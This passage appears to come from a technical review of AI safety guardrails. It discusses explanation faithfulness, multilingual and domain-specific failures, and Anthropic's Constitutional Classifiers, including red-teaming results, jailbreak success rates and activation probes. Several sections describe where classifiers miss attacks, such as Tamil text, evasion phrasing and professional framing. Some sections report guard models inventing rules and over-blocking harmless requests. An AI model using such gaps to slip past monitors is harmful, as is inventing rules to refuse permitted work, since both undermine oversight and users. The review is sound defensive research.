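The third system, LR-GUARD, can still produce the text later. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, built it as a faster version of ARBITER. They add 32 special tokens after the prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and sixteen for the comparison. The model processes all of these tokens in one pass because they are part of the input, whereas LPG needs a separate pass for each of its ten steps. LR-GUARD then writes a one-word choice, followed by a short record with the verdict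 and the exact phrases that make the prompt unsafe. On request, a second set of added weights turns the stored internal states into three passages like ARBITER's.

LR-GUARD is about as accurate as ARBITER. Trained and tested on the same data set, it had an F1 of 88.0 on AEGIS2.0, 88.9 on WildGuardMix and 83.7 on ToxicChat, compared with 87.2, 89.1 and 82.3 for ARBITER. On an H100 chip, it was much faster:

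| Milliseconds per prompt | One at a time | In batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, with written reasoning | 9,821 | 664 |
| LR-GUARD, one-word choice only | 70 | 25 |
| LR-GUARD, verdict and phrases | 505 | 61 |
| LR-GUARD, verdict, phrases and rebuilt reasoning | 2,800 | 145 |

The headline speed-up of 19.4 times compares the first and third rows for single prompts. In batches of 50, the speed-up is 10.9 times. Some of the gain probably comes from more efficient software, since LR-GUARD took an extra 2.3 seconds to produce its three passages, while ARBITER took about 9.3 seconds to write passages of the same kind. LR-GUARD is 5.5 times as fast as its own readable mode for single prompts and 2.4 times as fast in batches.

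That is still a large saving if few people ask for reasons. Suppose 1% of verdicts need an explanation. The average time for single prompts would be

505 + 0.01 × (2,800 − 505) ≈ 528 ms.

Islam and colleagues also list two similar systems, CoLaGuard and LatentGuard, whose developers report speed-ups of 9 to 13 times over their own models that reason in text. Each team used a different baseline, so these figures don't show which system is fastest.

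### When the reason and the verdict disagree

A guard model can write a sensible reason and then return a verdict that contradicts it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, treat a decision as a chain from policy to rationale to verdict, in which either link can break. Suppose that a policy bans help with fraud but doesn't mention lock-picking:

| Request | Rationale | Verdict | Broken link |
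|---|---|---|---|
| Write a text that looks like it came from my aunt's bank | This is phishing, which the policy bans | Safe | Rationale to verdict |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | This is an ordinary computer question | Harmful | Rationale to verdict |
| How do lock picks work? | The policy bans advice on lock-picking | Harmful | Policy to rationale |

Wang and colleagues call the first failure under-enforcement, which lets harm through, and the second over-enforcement, which blocks a harmless request. Anyone who reads the rationale can spot either one. The third is harder to notice because the rationale and verdict agree. A reader has to check the policy to discover that the model made up the rule, a fault OpenAI warns about in gpt-oss-safeguard.

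To measure the two links, Wang and colleagues have a language model give each decision two scores from 1 to 10, the first for whether the rationale applies the policy correctly and the second for whether the verdict follows from the rationale. If the rationale and verdict reach opposite conclusions, the second score should be between 1 and 3. The overall consistency score is a weighted average of the two.

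The researchers then train their own guard model, ConsisGuard, in two stages. In the first, another model receives the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes a rationale. The researchers discard rationales with low consistency scores and train ConsisGuard on the rest. In the second stage, they look for the parts of the network that matter most for writing the rationale and for choosing the verdict. They record the typical activity of both parts on highly consistent examples, and penalise ConsisGuard during training when its activity departs from that pattern. This is meant to keep the two processes connected inside the model, so that it doesn't just learn to write text that looks consistent.

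ConsisGuard, built on Qwen2.5 7B, has an average F1 of 81.58 on prompts and 81.65 on responses, compared with 80.82 and 81.22 for GuardReasoner-8B. The gains are small and depend on the underlying model. A version of ConsisGuard built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.59 on prompts, slightly below GuardReasoner. The first stage matters much more than the second, which raised F1 on prompts by only half a point.

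Both kinds of contradiction occurred in a model trained on unfiltered rationales. Filtering made them less common, and the second stage reduced them further. It is less clear how far to trust these reductions, because a model judged consistency. The researchers also used that model's scores to choose the training examples, so ConsisGuard may partly have learned to produce rationales that the judge scores highly. They acknowledge that the scores may inherit the judge's biases and suggest checking them with more people and more than one judge.

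The averages are also hard to interpret. ConsisGuard's consistency score on prompts is about 9.4 out of 10, which sounds as if contradictions were very rare. But if 95% of decisions scored 9.8 and 5% were complete contradictions that scored 2, the average would be

0.95 × 9.8 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.41.

Small differences between average scores mean little. The same untrained Qwen model scored 8.02 in one table and 8.39 in another, a larger difference than the 0.28 points ConsisGuard gained from its second stage. A guard model can also become more consistent without becoming better at recognising harm. A variant trained with a standard method that uses pairs of better and worse answers scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58).

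Islam and colleagues checked ARBITER for the same problem, and their figures are easier to interpret. Two human annotators examined 200 of its decisions, half on safe prompts and half on unsafe ones. ARBITER's comparison of the two cases agreed with its final verdict about 85% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other on 97.5% of the decisions.

Some of these mismatches may be unfinished arguments rather than contradictions. ARBITER's training examples limited the comparison to 40 tokens, and in about 15% of the decisions at least one passage failed to serve its purpose, which for the comparison is to choose a side. Still, the verdict doesn't seem to depend entirely on the comparison. The comparison reached the correct conclusion about 80% of the time, while ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that about 86% of its verdicts would be right on a sample like this one. When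 the two disagreed, the verdict was probably right more often than the comparison, and a reviewer who relied on the comparison would have overturned some correct verdicts.

### Reasons written afterwards

An explanation can agree perfectly with a verdict without having caused it. YuFeng-XGuard, for example, writes its explanation after choosing the code, so the explanation can't have caused that choice. It may still describe features of the text that influenced the choice. But the model learned to write an explanation that fits the code, and it could do that just as well for a wrong code.

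One of the team's own examples shows that a faulty explanation can look convincing. The operator's rule bans suggestive descriptions of body parts, such as collarbones, that use more than three adjectives. In the text, a woman's "delicate, slender, porcelain-white fingers" trace the "smooth, elegant curve" of her collarbone. YuFeng-XGuard flags it with a confidence of 0.90, on the grounds that it describes the collarbone with four adjectives. The explanation then lists five, three of which describe the fingers. Neither body part has more than three. The verdict might be right if the rule applies to the whole sentence, but the stated reason is wrong. A reader skimming the explanation might miss the error, because it names a body part, gives a number and quotes words from the text.

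An explanation can also hide how close a decision was. In another example, the operator has narrowed the rule on terrorism to cover only explicit praise for the leaders of recognised terrorist groups. YuFeng-XGuard classifies a text as safe when it expresses sympathy for an unnamed armed group. Its confidence is only 0.45, but the explanation reads like a settled judgment. An operator that shows reviewers the explanation should also show them the confidence score.

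Thresholds can make an explanation contradict the verdict, even when the model and the threshold both work as designed. In the team's tests on responses, the software blocked a response only if the model's confidence was at least 0.8. If the model chose "dangerous weapons" with a confidence of 0.7, the software would let the response through, but anyone who then asked for an explanation would get an argument that the response was dangerous.

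Writing the explanation first allows it to influence the verdict. The Alibaba team's experiment suggests that it does, since accuracy changed when the explanation came first, though it fell without the extra training. But even an explanation written first may not be faithful. Islam and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model's written reasoning can seem plausible without reflecting the real basis of its answer. They also criticise the common practice of training guard models on justifications written by a larger model that was given the correct verdict. The training data for LPG and ConsisGuard was made this way. This method keeps wrong conclusions out of the examples, but it teaches the guard model to justify a known verdict instead of working one out.

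For every prompt, ARBITER generates one argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe. Because a defence of either verdict is so easy to generate, a fluent one is weak evidence that the verdict is right or that the argument led to it.

LR-GUARD's rebuilt reasoning is further removed from the decision. The researchers trained it to resemble what ARBITER would have written, and it mostly does. One annotator compared the two texts for 100 prompts and judged that all three passages kept the meaning of ARBITER's in 72% of cases. The rebuilt comparison agreed with LR-GUARD's verdict in 85% of cases. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, the averages were between 0.83 and 0.89, but such measures can give high scores to texts that reach opposite conclusions about the same prompt.

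All of this measures how well LR-GUARD imitates ARBITER. To show that an explanation describes LR-GUARD's own decision, the researchers would need evidence that the explanation depends on the internal states behind that decision. Islam and colleagues have half of that evidence, because they showed that the states at the 32 special tokens affect the verdict. When they replaced these states with states from another prompt with the same correct label, the model became more confident in the right answer. States from a prompt with the opposite label generally made it less confident.

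It is still unclear whether the special tokens' states also determine the rebuilt text. When the model reconstructs its reasoning, it can use the original prompt as well as the special tokens, so it might compose a plausible argument from the prompt alone, much as it would for a prompt it had never judged. Swapping the states and then rebuilding the text would help settle this. If the verdict changed but the argument stayed the same, the text would be of little use as a record of the decision.

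The training may even have created some mismatches between explanation and verdict. When ARBITER's verdict on a training example was wrong, the researchers dropped part of its guidance so that LR-GUARD could learn the right verdict. They describe no such exception for the rebuilt text, which LR-GUARD was trained to match to ARBITER's reasoning. If they made none, LR-GUARD learned to give the correct verdict on those examples but reconstruct an argument for the wrong one.

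Explanations on demand also complicate appeals. A user may challenge a decision weeks later, after the operator has updated the model or the policy. To explain the original decision, the operator needs the text, policy and model version used at the time. Without them, it can only explain how the current system would decide.

### Deleting the evidence

Short quotations from the prompt are easier to test than paragraphs of reasoning. When ARBITER flags a prompt, it lists the exact words or phrases that make the prompt unsafe. If those phrases matter to the verdict, deleting them should make the model less confident. Islam and colleagues tested this on prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged:

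1. Record the probability that ARBITER gives to "unsafe" for the original prompt.
2. Delete the first phrase it cited and run the check again.
3. Repeat with the first two phrases deleted, then the first three, then all of them.
4. Average the drop in probability over all the prompts.

The average drop is called comprehensiveness. If p is the original probability and q is the probability after deletion, it is the mean of p − q, so a larger value means that the phrases mattered more. These are the average probabilities of "unsafe" when ARBITER was trained and tested on the same data set:

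| Data set | Original | One phrase deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

With every cited phrase removed, the average probability ranged from 0.19 to 0.56 across the tests, including those on data sets that ARBITER hadn't trained on. The cited phrases clearly matter on AEGIS2.0. On WildGuardMix, the average stayed above one half, so much of the evidence must have been elsewhere in the prompt. A person who removed the cited phrases and tried again might well find the prompt still blocked and have no better idea of what was wrong with it.

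The test's weakness is that deleting the harmful part of a prompt should make any competent guard model less confident, whichever words it had relied on before. For example, deleting "forge a prescription" from "How do I forge a prescription?" leaves only the harmless "How do I?" A drop in probability may therefore mean only that ARBITER cited the harmful part of the prompt. That is useful to know, but it doesn't establish that the cited phrases explain the verdict.

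Deleting the same number of other words, chosen at random, would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the sentence, but Islam and colleagues report no such control. Another useful test would be to delete harmful phrases that ARBITER didn't cite. If the probability fell just as far, the list of phrases it cited would be a poor guide to what it had relied on. The researchers also tested only correct flags, although explanations are often most needed when the guardrail has blocked something harmless.

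A separate test measured how well the cited phrases match annotations of what makes each prompt unsafe. When ARBITER was trained and tested on the same data set, its phrases had an F1 of 76.4 on AEGIS2.0, 78.1 on WildGuardMix and 66.7 on ToxicChat. LR-GUARD's phrases scored about as well. These scores measure whether the phrases look right to a reader, while the deletion test measures whether they affect the model. ARBITER's phrases matched the annotations best on WildGuardMix, where they had the least influence on its verdict.

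The removal test that Li and colleagues ran on DynaGuard serves the same purpose for a model that names a rule. With LPG, the test takes under a second and needs no written reasoning. It doesn't explain why LPG flagged the text under that rule, so the person affected would still have to work that out from the rule's wording.

### Whether reasons help reviewers

Annotators rated ARBITER's and LR-GUARD's reasoning as text but didn't use it to decide whether to uphold a block, so their scores don't show whether the reasoning would help a moderator make better decisions.

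A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same flagged items but show rationales to only one. Many of the verdicts would need to be wrong, because a reviewer who accepts every verdict does well when the guardrail is usually right. The main results would be how many wrong and how many correct verdicts each group overturned, and how long it took. A third group could see only the cited phrase or rule, to test whether the full rationale adds anything.

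Rationales could help or hurt human review. A cited phrase can direct a reviewer to the relevant line of a long conversation, and a reviewer with the policy open can easily catch an invented rule. But a confident paragraph can persuade a tired reviewer to accept a bad verdict, as the collarbone example might. Anthropic withholds an agent's own prose from Claude Code's automated check for a similar reason. An operator could take a milder precaution with human reviewers and ask for their judgment before showing them the model's reason. This would lose some of the time a rationale might save, but the operator would get an independent label for every item reviewed.

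## One guardrail across industries and languages

A guardrail's error rates vary widely between industries and languages, even when the model and its settings stay the same. Operators would still like to tune one guardrail and use it everywhere, because each additional guardrail needs its own testing and upkeep.

### Policies from eight fields

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested guard models against real policies from social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. The data set is also known as PolyGuard and GuardSet-X. For most fields, the researchers built it in four steps:

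1. An AI agent collected more than 150 policy documents, including Instagram's rules, guidance from US bar associations and the EU's AI Act.
2. A language model extracted specific prohibitions and merged the duplicates, which left more than 1,000 rules.
3. Models with little or no safety training wrote items that break each rule.
4. A model changed a few words in each item to make its purpose harmless while keeping the sensitive topic.

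The result is more than 100,000 items, about half of them harmless. Kang and colleagues ran 19 guardrails on them, including open guard models and commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. They report F1 and recall for each field. On a test set that is half harmful, these two figures also determine the false positive rate:

false positive rate = 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall.

In this table, the first figure is the share of violations caught, and the second is the estimated share of harmless items wrongly flagged:

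| | Online communities | Finance | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 87% / 59% | 86% / 4% | 74% / 11% | 55% / 17% |
| WildGuard | 88% / 49% | 77% / 1% | 64% / 3% | 50% / 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60% / 23% | 61% / 47% | 66% / 67% | 29% / 20% |

The estimates are rough, because the published scores probably average several groups of items. Still, an operator who tested Granite Guardian only on finance would expect few false alarms and then get many on a discussion forum. In law, Llama Guard 4 flagged harmless items about as often as harmful ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart.

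Some of the variation comes from how the researchers made the items. The harmless finance requests were new, ordinary questions, while the harmless forum posts were lightly edited violations, which are harder to recognise as harmless. This difference may explain much of Granite Guardian's gap, but it can't explain Llama Guard 4's results, which show the opposite pattern.

Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 11% of violations in online communities and none in finance. The service screens for hateful, sexual and violent content and self-harm, so it would miss requests for help with insider trading even if it were more accurate within those categories.

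Resistance to attack also varied by field. Kang and colleagues took violations that five leading guardrails had all caught and added text designed to evade detection. WildGuard then missed 4% of the finance items and 35% of the human resources items.

### The same request at a school and an employer

Suppose that someone pastes in a list of names and dates of birth and writes: "Sort these applicants by age and put the ten youngest in group A." At a primary school that assigns children to classes by age, this is routine. At a company choosing whom to interview, it would break a rule against selecting candidates by age. (The example is invented, but GuardSet-X covers both education and hiring.)

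If a request breaks the company's rules but not the school's, a guard model that receives only the request computes the same score in both places, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Letting the request through means missing a violation at the company, and blocking it means a false alarm at the school. More training wouldn't help, because the text of the request doesn't show which rules apply. The operator has to tell the guardrail where the request came from, supply the local rule at run time, or use separate guardrails.

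### Mozilla.ai's tests in English and Farsi

The software company Mozilla.ai tested guardrails on advice for asylum seekers, which can be dangerous without looking harmful. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of telling a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy. That is good advice for a tourist who has lost a passport, but it could expose the asylum seeker to arrest or deportation.

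The researchers wrote 30 questions in English, made Farsi versions that a person checked, and asked three chatbots all 60. Three guardrails then judged each answer under the same policy in English and in Farsi. The policy covered practicality, accuracy, safety, tone, fairness and access to information. One researcher, who is fluent in Farsi, also scored the answers.

Translating the policy often changed the verdict, though it shouldn't. Glider scores answers from 0 to 4, and its score changed by at least two points on 78 of 180 answers (43%). GPT-5-nano, a general-purpose model that gave a pass or fail, changed its verdict on about 15%. Some of these changes may be random, since a guardrail can give different results when it repeats the same check. When the policy was in Farsi, Glider's written reasons sometimes cited names that weren't in the answer.

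FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, moved by two points on only three answers. But it gave nearly everything a high score, and its comparisons between languages were poor. These are the average scores, with FlowJudge using the English policy:

| Chatbot | Human, Farsi answers | Human, English answers | FlowJudge, Farsi answers | FlowJudge, English answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.31 | 4.53 | 4.72 | 4.83 |
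| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 3.93 | 4.56 | 4.16 |
| Mistral Small | 3.55 | 4.10 | 4.65 | 4.20 |

The human reviewer scored the English answers higher for all three chatbots, while FlowJudge scored the Farsi answers higher for two of them. An operator relying on FlowJudge would have concluded that Farsi speakers were getting better advice when they were probably getting worse. Glider instead exaggerated the English advantage for GPT-4o. Under the English policy, it scored the Farsi answers 0.9 points below the English ones, while the reviewer saw a gap of only 0.13 on the same scale. With only one reviewer, small differences in the human scores mean little.

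None of the guardrails could look anything up. When asked how long a rejected asylum seeker in Milan has to appeal, the chatbots gave inconsistent deadlines of around 15 and 30 days, yet FlowJudge still described an answer as factual.

The team therefore built a version that could use tools such as web search, and demonstrated it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Thirty-five participants compared the guardrail's verdicts with and without tools on the same answers. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad and Nissani, 2026) reports that 90% of the verdicts agreed. In one case, checking the facts raised an answer's score. In another, the search found an error that the guardrail without tools had missed, and the verdict fell from pass to borderline.

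The 90% figure probably understates the effect of searching, because one of the models rarely searched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in every run and made 4.1 tool calls on average, while GPT-5 Nano made 0.2. If half of the runs used GPT-5 Nano and none of its verdicts changed, 20% of Claude's did. The session had no set of correct verdicts to compare against, so it doesn't show whether searching made the guardrail more accurate.

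### Missing language data

A guard model may do badly in a language simply because it saw little of that language in training. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 guardrails on 1,341 texts in Singlish (a creole spoken in Singapore that is based on English) and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They report only F1. But 76.6% of the texts are harmful, which is enough to work out a range for the share of harmful texts that each guardrail caught:

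| | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 65–85% | 70–92% | 73–95% | 71–93% |
| WildGuard 7B | 65–85% | 52–68% | 24–32% | 1–2% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 50–65% | under 1% | 10–13% | under 1% |

The low end of each range assumes no false alarms, and the high end assumes the guardrail flagged every harmless text. WildGuard caught most of the harm in Singlish but missed at least 98% of it in Tamil. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained on many languages, had no such drop, so it was possible to judge the Tamil texts. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports a similar drop for WildGuard on the RTP-LX test, where its F1 was 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic.

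Amazon's figures may be somewhat too low for ordinary traffic, because Chua and colleagues produced about a fifth of the texts by searching for mistakes made by five guardrails, including Amazon's. Readers also can't judge false alarms from F1 here, since a program that flagged everything would score 86.8 and no guardrail averaged above 82.3.

Guardrails may be able to catch some of the harmful content they now miss in languages other than English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on prompts that people had checked in seven Southeast Asian languages. On general safety topics, the average AUPRC was only 5.7 points lower than in English. Since AUPRC doesn't depend on the threshold, some of the misses may come from a default threshold that doesn't suit the language. Setting a separate threshold for each language might then help, but it wouldn't be enough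 for a model that doesn't understand the text at all.

Missing data can also cause false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how guard models can learn to give text in non-Latin scripts a higher risk score, whatever the text means. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much when users' instructions were in languages other than English. The models that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Tests in English revealed neither problem. An operator therefore needs the rates of both false alarms and missed violations for every language it serves, because a guardrail that is too lax in one language may not be too lax in another.

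### Dialect and group identity

A dialect can be scarce in training data even when its language is common. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major data sets. Singlish speakers say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) to express frustration, but Chua and colleagues found that most guardrails flagged the phrase as a serious risk of self-harm. Setting one threshold for all English wouldn't fix this, because a guardrail lenient enough to allow the idiom could miss real threats of suicide.

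*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examines whether the group a sentence mentions changes the verdict of general-purpose language models used to detect hate speech. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but the statements also differed in wording. When the researchers changed only the group, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8.

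Much of the original gap therefore came from the kinds of sentences in the test. False positives for gay people, for instance, were concentrated in reclaimed slurs and words that also have an innocent meaning. Differences in missed hate speech mostly remained when the wording was the same, so the group itself seems to matter more for those errors.

Whether the group's name or its way of speaking triggered the flag makes little difference to the people whose messages are blocked, but it matters a lot to the operator because the two problems need different fixes. Swapping group names in the training examples could reduce a bias about identity, but teaching a model to recognise reclaimed slurs requires real examples of how people use them.

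### Rules that don't fit local law or custom

A guard model can understand a language and still apply the wrong rules. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines, and used language models to write test items directly in 13 language settings, without translation. On the simplest items, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% of the violations, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 1%. Both did much better on tests of general harm, including multilingual ones.

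gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 94%, but it received the relevant rule with each item, while the models with fixed categories did not. It also wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless items, compared with 6% for Qwen3Guard. The comparison suggests that supplying the rule helps, though the models differ in other ways too.

On harder items, which added local detail and phrased the violations as professional enquiries, Qwen3Guard caught only 4% of violations and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72%. The professional phrasing also disguised the violations, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from local context. The labels are also imperfect. Five language models had to largely agree on each one, but human annotators matched the final labels only 81.6% of the time.

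An operator entering a new country needs someone who knows its law and customs to review the policy, and a guard model that can apply the changes, because more training data in the local language won't add a rule that the policy lacks. Even after that review, people may still disagree about the right rule. Tasawong and colleagues found that Thai annotators disagreed about criticism of the royal family. Insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand, while criticising it is legal but offends some people. The researchers labelled such cases "sensitive", then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. An operator has to make a similar choice, and should write it into the policy instead of leaving it to the model.

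### Test labels translated without review

A multilingual test can count a guardrail's correct decision as an error. Many such tests consist of translated English prompts that keep their original labels. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to rate 945 translated prompts from MultiJail, a widely used set in ten languages. They found notable problems in 11%. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A guardrail that allows the translated request is correct, but the test counts it as a miss.

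Native speakers rated 40 of the prompts, about 4%, as poor or unintelligible. If all 40 had lost their harmful meaning, a perfect guardrail would appear to miss 4% of harm. An error of that size could reverse a close ranking, but it is far too small to explain WildGuard's results in Tamil. Zhang and colleagues studied chatbots' own refusals and likewise found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how unexpectedly hard a prompt was in another language. Serious mistranslations mattered mainly in a few extreme cases.

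A good translation doesn't guarantee a correct label either. The native speakers looked at 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to things unfamiliar outside the United States, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. Reviewers therefore need to check the label as well as the wording.

An operator can use the same kind of review to find out why its guardrail fails in a particular language. A native speaker first checks whether each failed item still deserves its label. If it does, the operator tests the guardrail on an accurate English version. If the guardrail classifies that version correctly, this suggests that language data is missing, and the operator can try another threshold or another model. If the English version fails too, the operator can add the local rule to the policy and run the check again.

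## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

An operator that can't make one guardrail accurate in every field can limit it to a few dangerous fields. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and leave most other harms to other safeguards. Anthropic described the first generation in early 2025 and the second in January 2026. The second generation costs about a thirtieth as much to run. It may also be harder to break, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

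### The 2025 method

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a constitution, Anthropic's name for the written rules used to generate a classifier's training examples. The one they published covers chemical weapons. It lists harmful topics, such as producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and a larger number of harmless ones, such as cleaning products and school chemistry. Phishing scams and fake IDs also count as harmless here because they are unrelated to chemical weapons.

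The researchers turned these lists into classifiers in four steps:

1. A version of Claude trained to help with any request wrote questions on every topic, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals.
2. Software translated and paraphrased these texts and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the same content appeared in many forms.
3. The researchers added ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.
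4. They trained two language models on the result, one to check the user's input and one to check Claude's output.

Like the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, the output classifier gives a new score after every token. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, it stopped 1.17% of them only after harmful information had appeared.

The best-known results come from two versions of the system. In tests of the first, a prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it for rewards of up to $15,000. None found one strategy that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

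The second version had smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers had removed prompts that failed even on a model without safeguards, so the 86% is not typical of jailbreaks in general. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant.

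The classifiers would have affected chemists more than other users. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem was partly the models' limited ability in advanced chemistry.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system built to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight such questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

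### Reading the answer together with the question

The 2025 output classifier received Claude's answer without the question, and many answers are impossible to judge that way. For example, "Heat it gently, then filter it" is harmless in a stock recipe but dangerous in an answer about a nerve agent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It checks the question first, then checks the question together with the answer so far after each batch of tokens Claude writes. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges.

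Anthropic again paid people to look for weaknesses. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to at least six of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an answer from a model without safeguards. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the new one, so the rate fell by about half. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation, because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 processed answers that a smaller model had handled before.

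### What the cascade saves

To reduce this overhead, the researchers built a cascade with a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller model doesn't block anything when it flags an exchange, so its threshold can be low enough to catch nearly all known attacks, though this also causes many false alarms.

The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = first-stage cost + share passed on × second-stage cost.

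The first-stage model costs about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the average is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The cascade therefore uses a little under half as much compute as running the larger model on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier, but a factor of three comes from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. The first stage then accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so the next step was to reduce the compute it used.

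### The probe

The researchers did this by replacing the first-stage model with a probe on Claude's own activations. After each token, every layer of Claude produces a list of them. The probe joins these lists into one long list, a(t), multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z(t) = W · a(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(t)))

W contains the learned weights, b is a constant, and p(t) is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to token t. A score z of 0 means a probability of 50%, −4 means about 2%, and +4 means about 98%.

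For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe trained in the simplest way is unreliable at judging an answer token by token, so Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways.

The first change averages the score over the latest 16 tokens:

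m(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16.

Suppose one odd word gets a score of +20 in a passage where all the other tokens get −4. Without averaging, that word would trigger a flag. The average over 16 tokens is (20 − 15 × 4) / 16 = −2.5, which is on the harmless side. A harmful passage keeps the score high for many tokens, so the average also rises, though a few tokens later than the raw score. In practice, the probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because the software then needs to store only one number.

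The second change affects which tokens count most in training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. For example, two conversations might open with the same paragraph on storing chemicals safely, after which one discusses cleaning products and the other turns to making a weapon. The opening is harmless in both, but the second conversation's label marks it as "harmful" along with the rest.

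If every token counted equally, training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmful in the first conversation and as harmless in the second. The best compromise would be a probability of 50%, which is too high for a harmless paragraph and could lead the system to block people who ask about cleaning products. The probe scores the opening without access to the text that follows, so training shouldn't penalise it for failing to predict that text.

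Cunningham and colleagues give each token a weight that rises steeply with its averaged score:

w(t) = exp(m(t)/τ) / Σ exp(m(s)/τ)

loss = Σ w(t) × error(t)

The first sum runs over all scored positions s in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The error is −log q(t) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − q(t)) if it is harmless, where q(t) is the probability that corresponds to m(t). The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much of the weight goes to the highest scores.

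Two invented exchanges, each with 100 scored tokens, show the effect. The first is harmful, and the probe correctly scores the 90 harmless opening tokens at −4 and the 10 harmful tokens that follow at +4. The second is harmless, and the probe correctly scores 99 tokens at −4 but mistakenly scores one at +4.

| Exchange | Loss if all tokens count equally | Loss with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a long harmless opening | 3.62 | 0.03 |
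| Harmless, with one confident mistake | 0.06 | 3.89 |

With equal weights, training would heavily penalise the probe that judged every token correctly and barely penalise the one that raised a false alarm. The new weights reverse this. That suits a system that checks answers as they appear, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. The 2025 output classifier dealt with the same problem by using the highest score so far, but the weighted loss worked better in tests on the probe.

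The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, by people whose work they had not used for training. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. That was better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as good as the larger one, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so this test doesn't cover very long inputs, which Google DeepMind has studied with probes for its Gemini models.

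Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose how much weight to give each using the same exchanges on which they reported the result, which would normally inflate it. But equal weights did nearly as well, so the bias is probably small.

A probe has to be trained for the particular model it guards, because activations have different meanings in different models. An operator who changes models therefore needs a new probe but can keep the same external classifier.

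### The complete system

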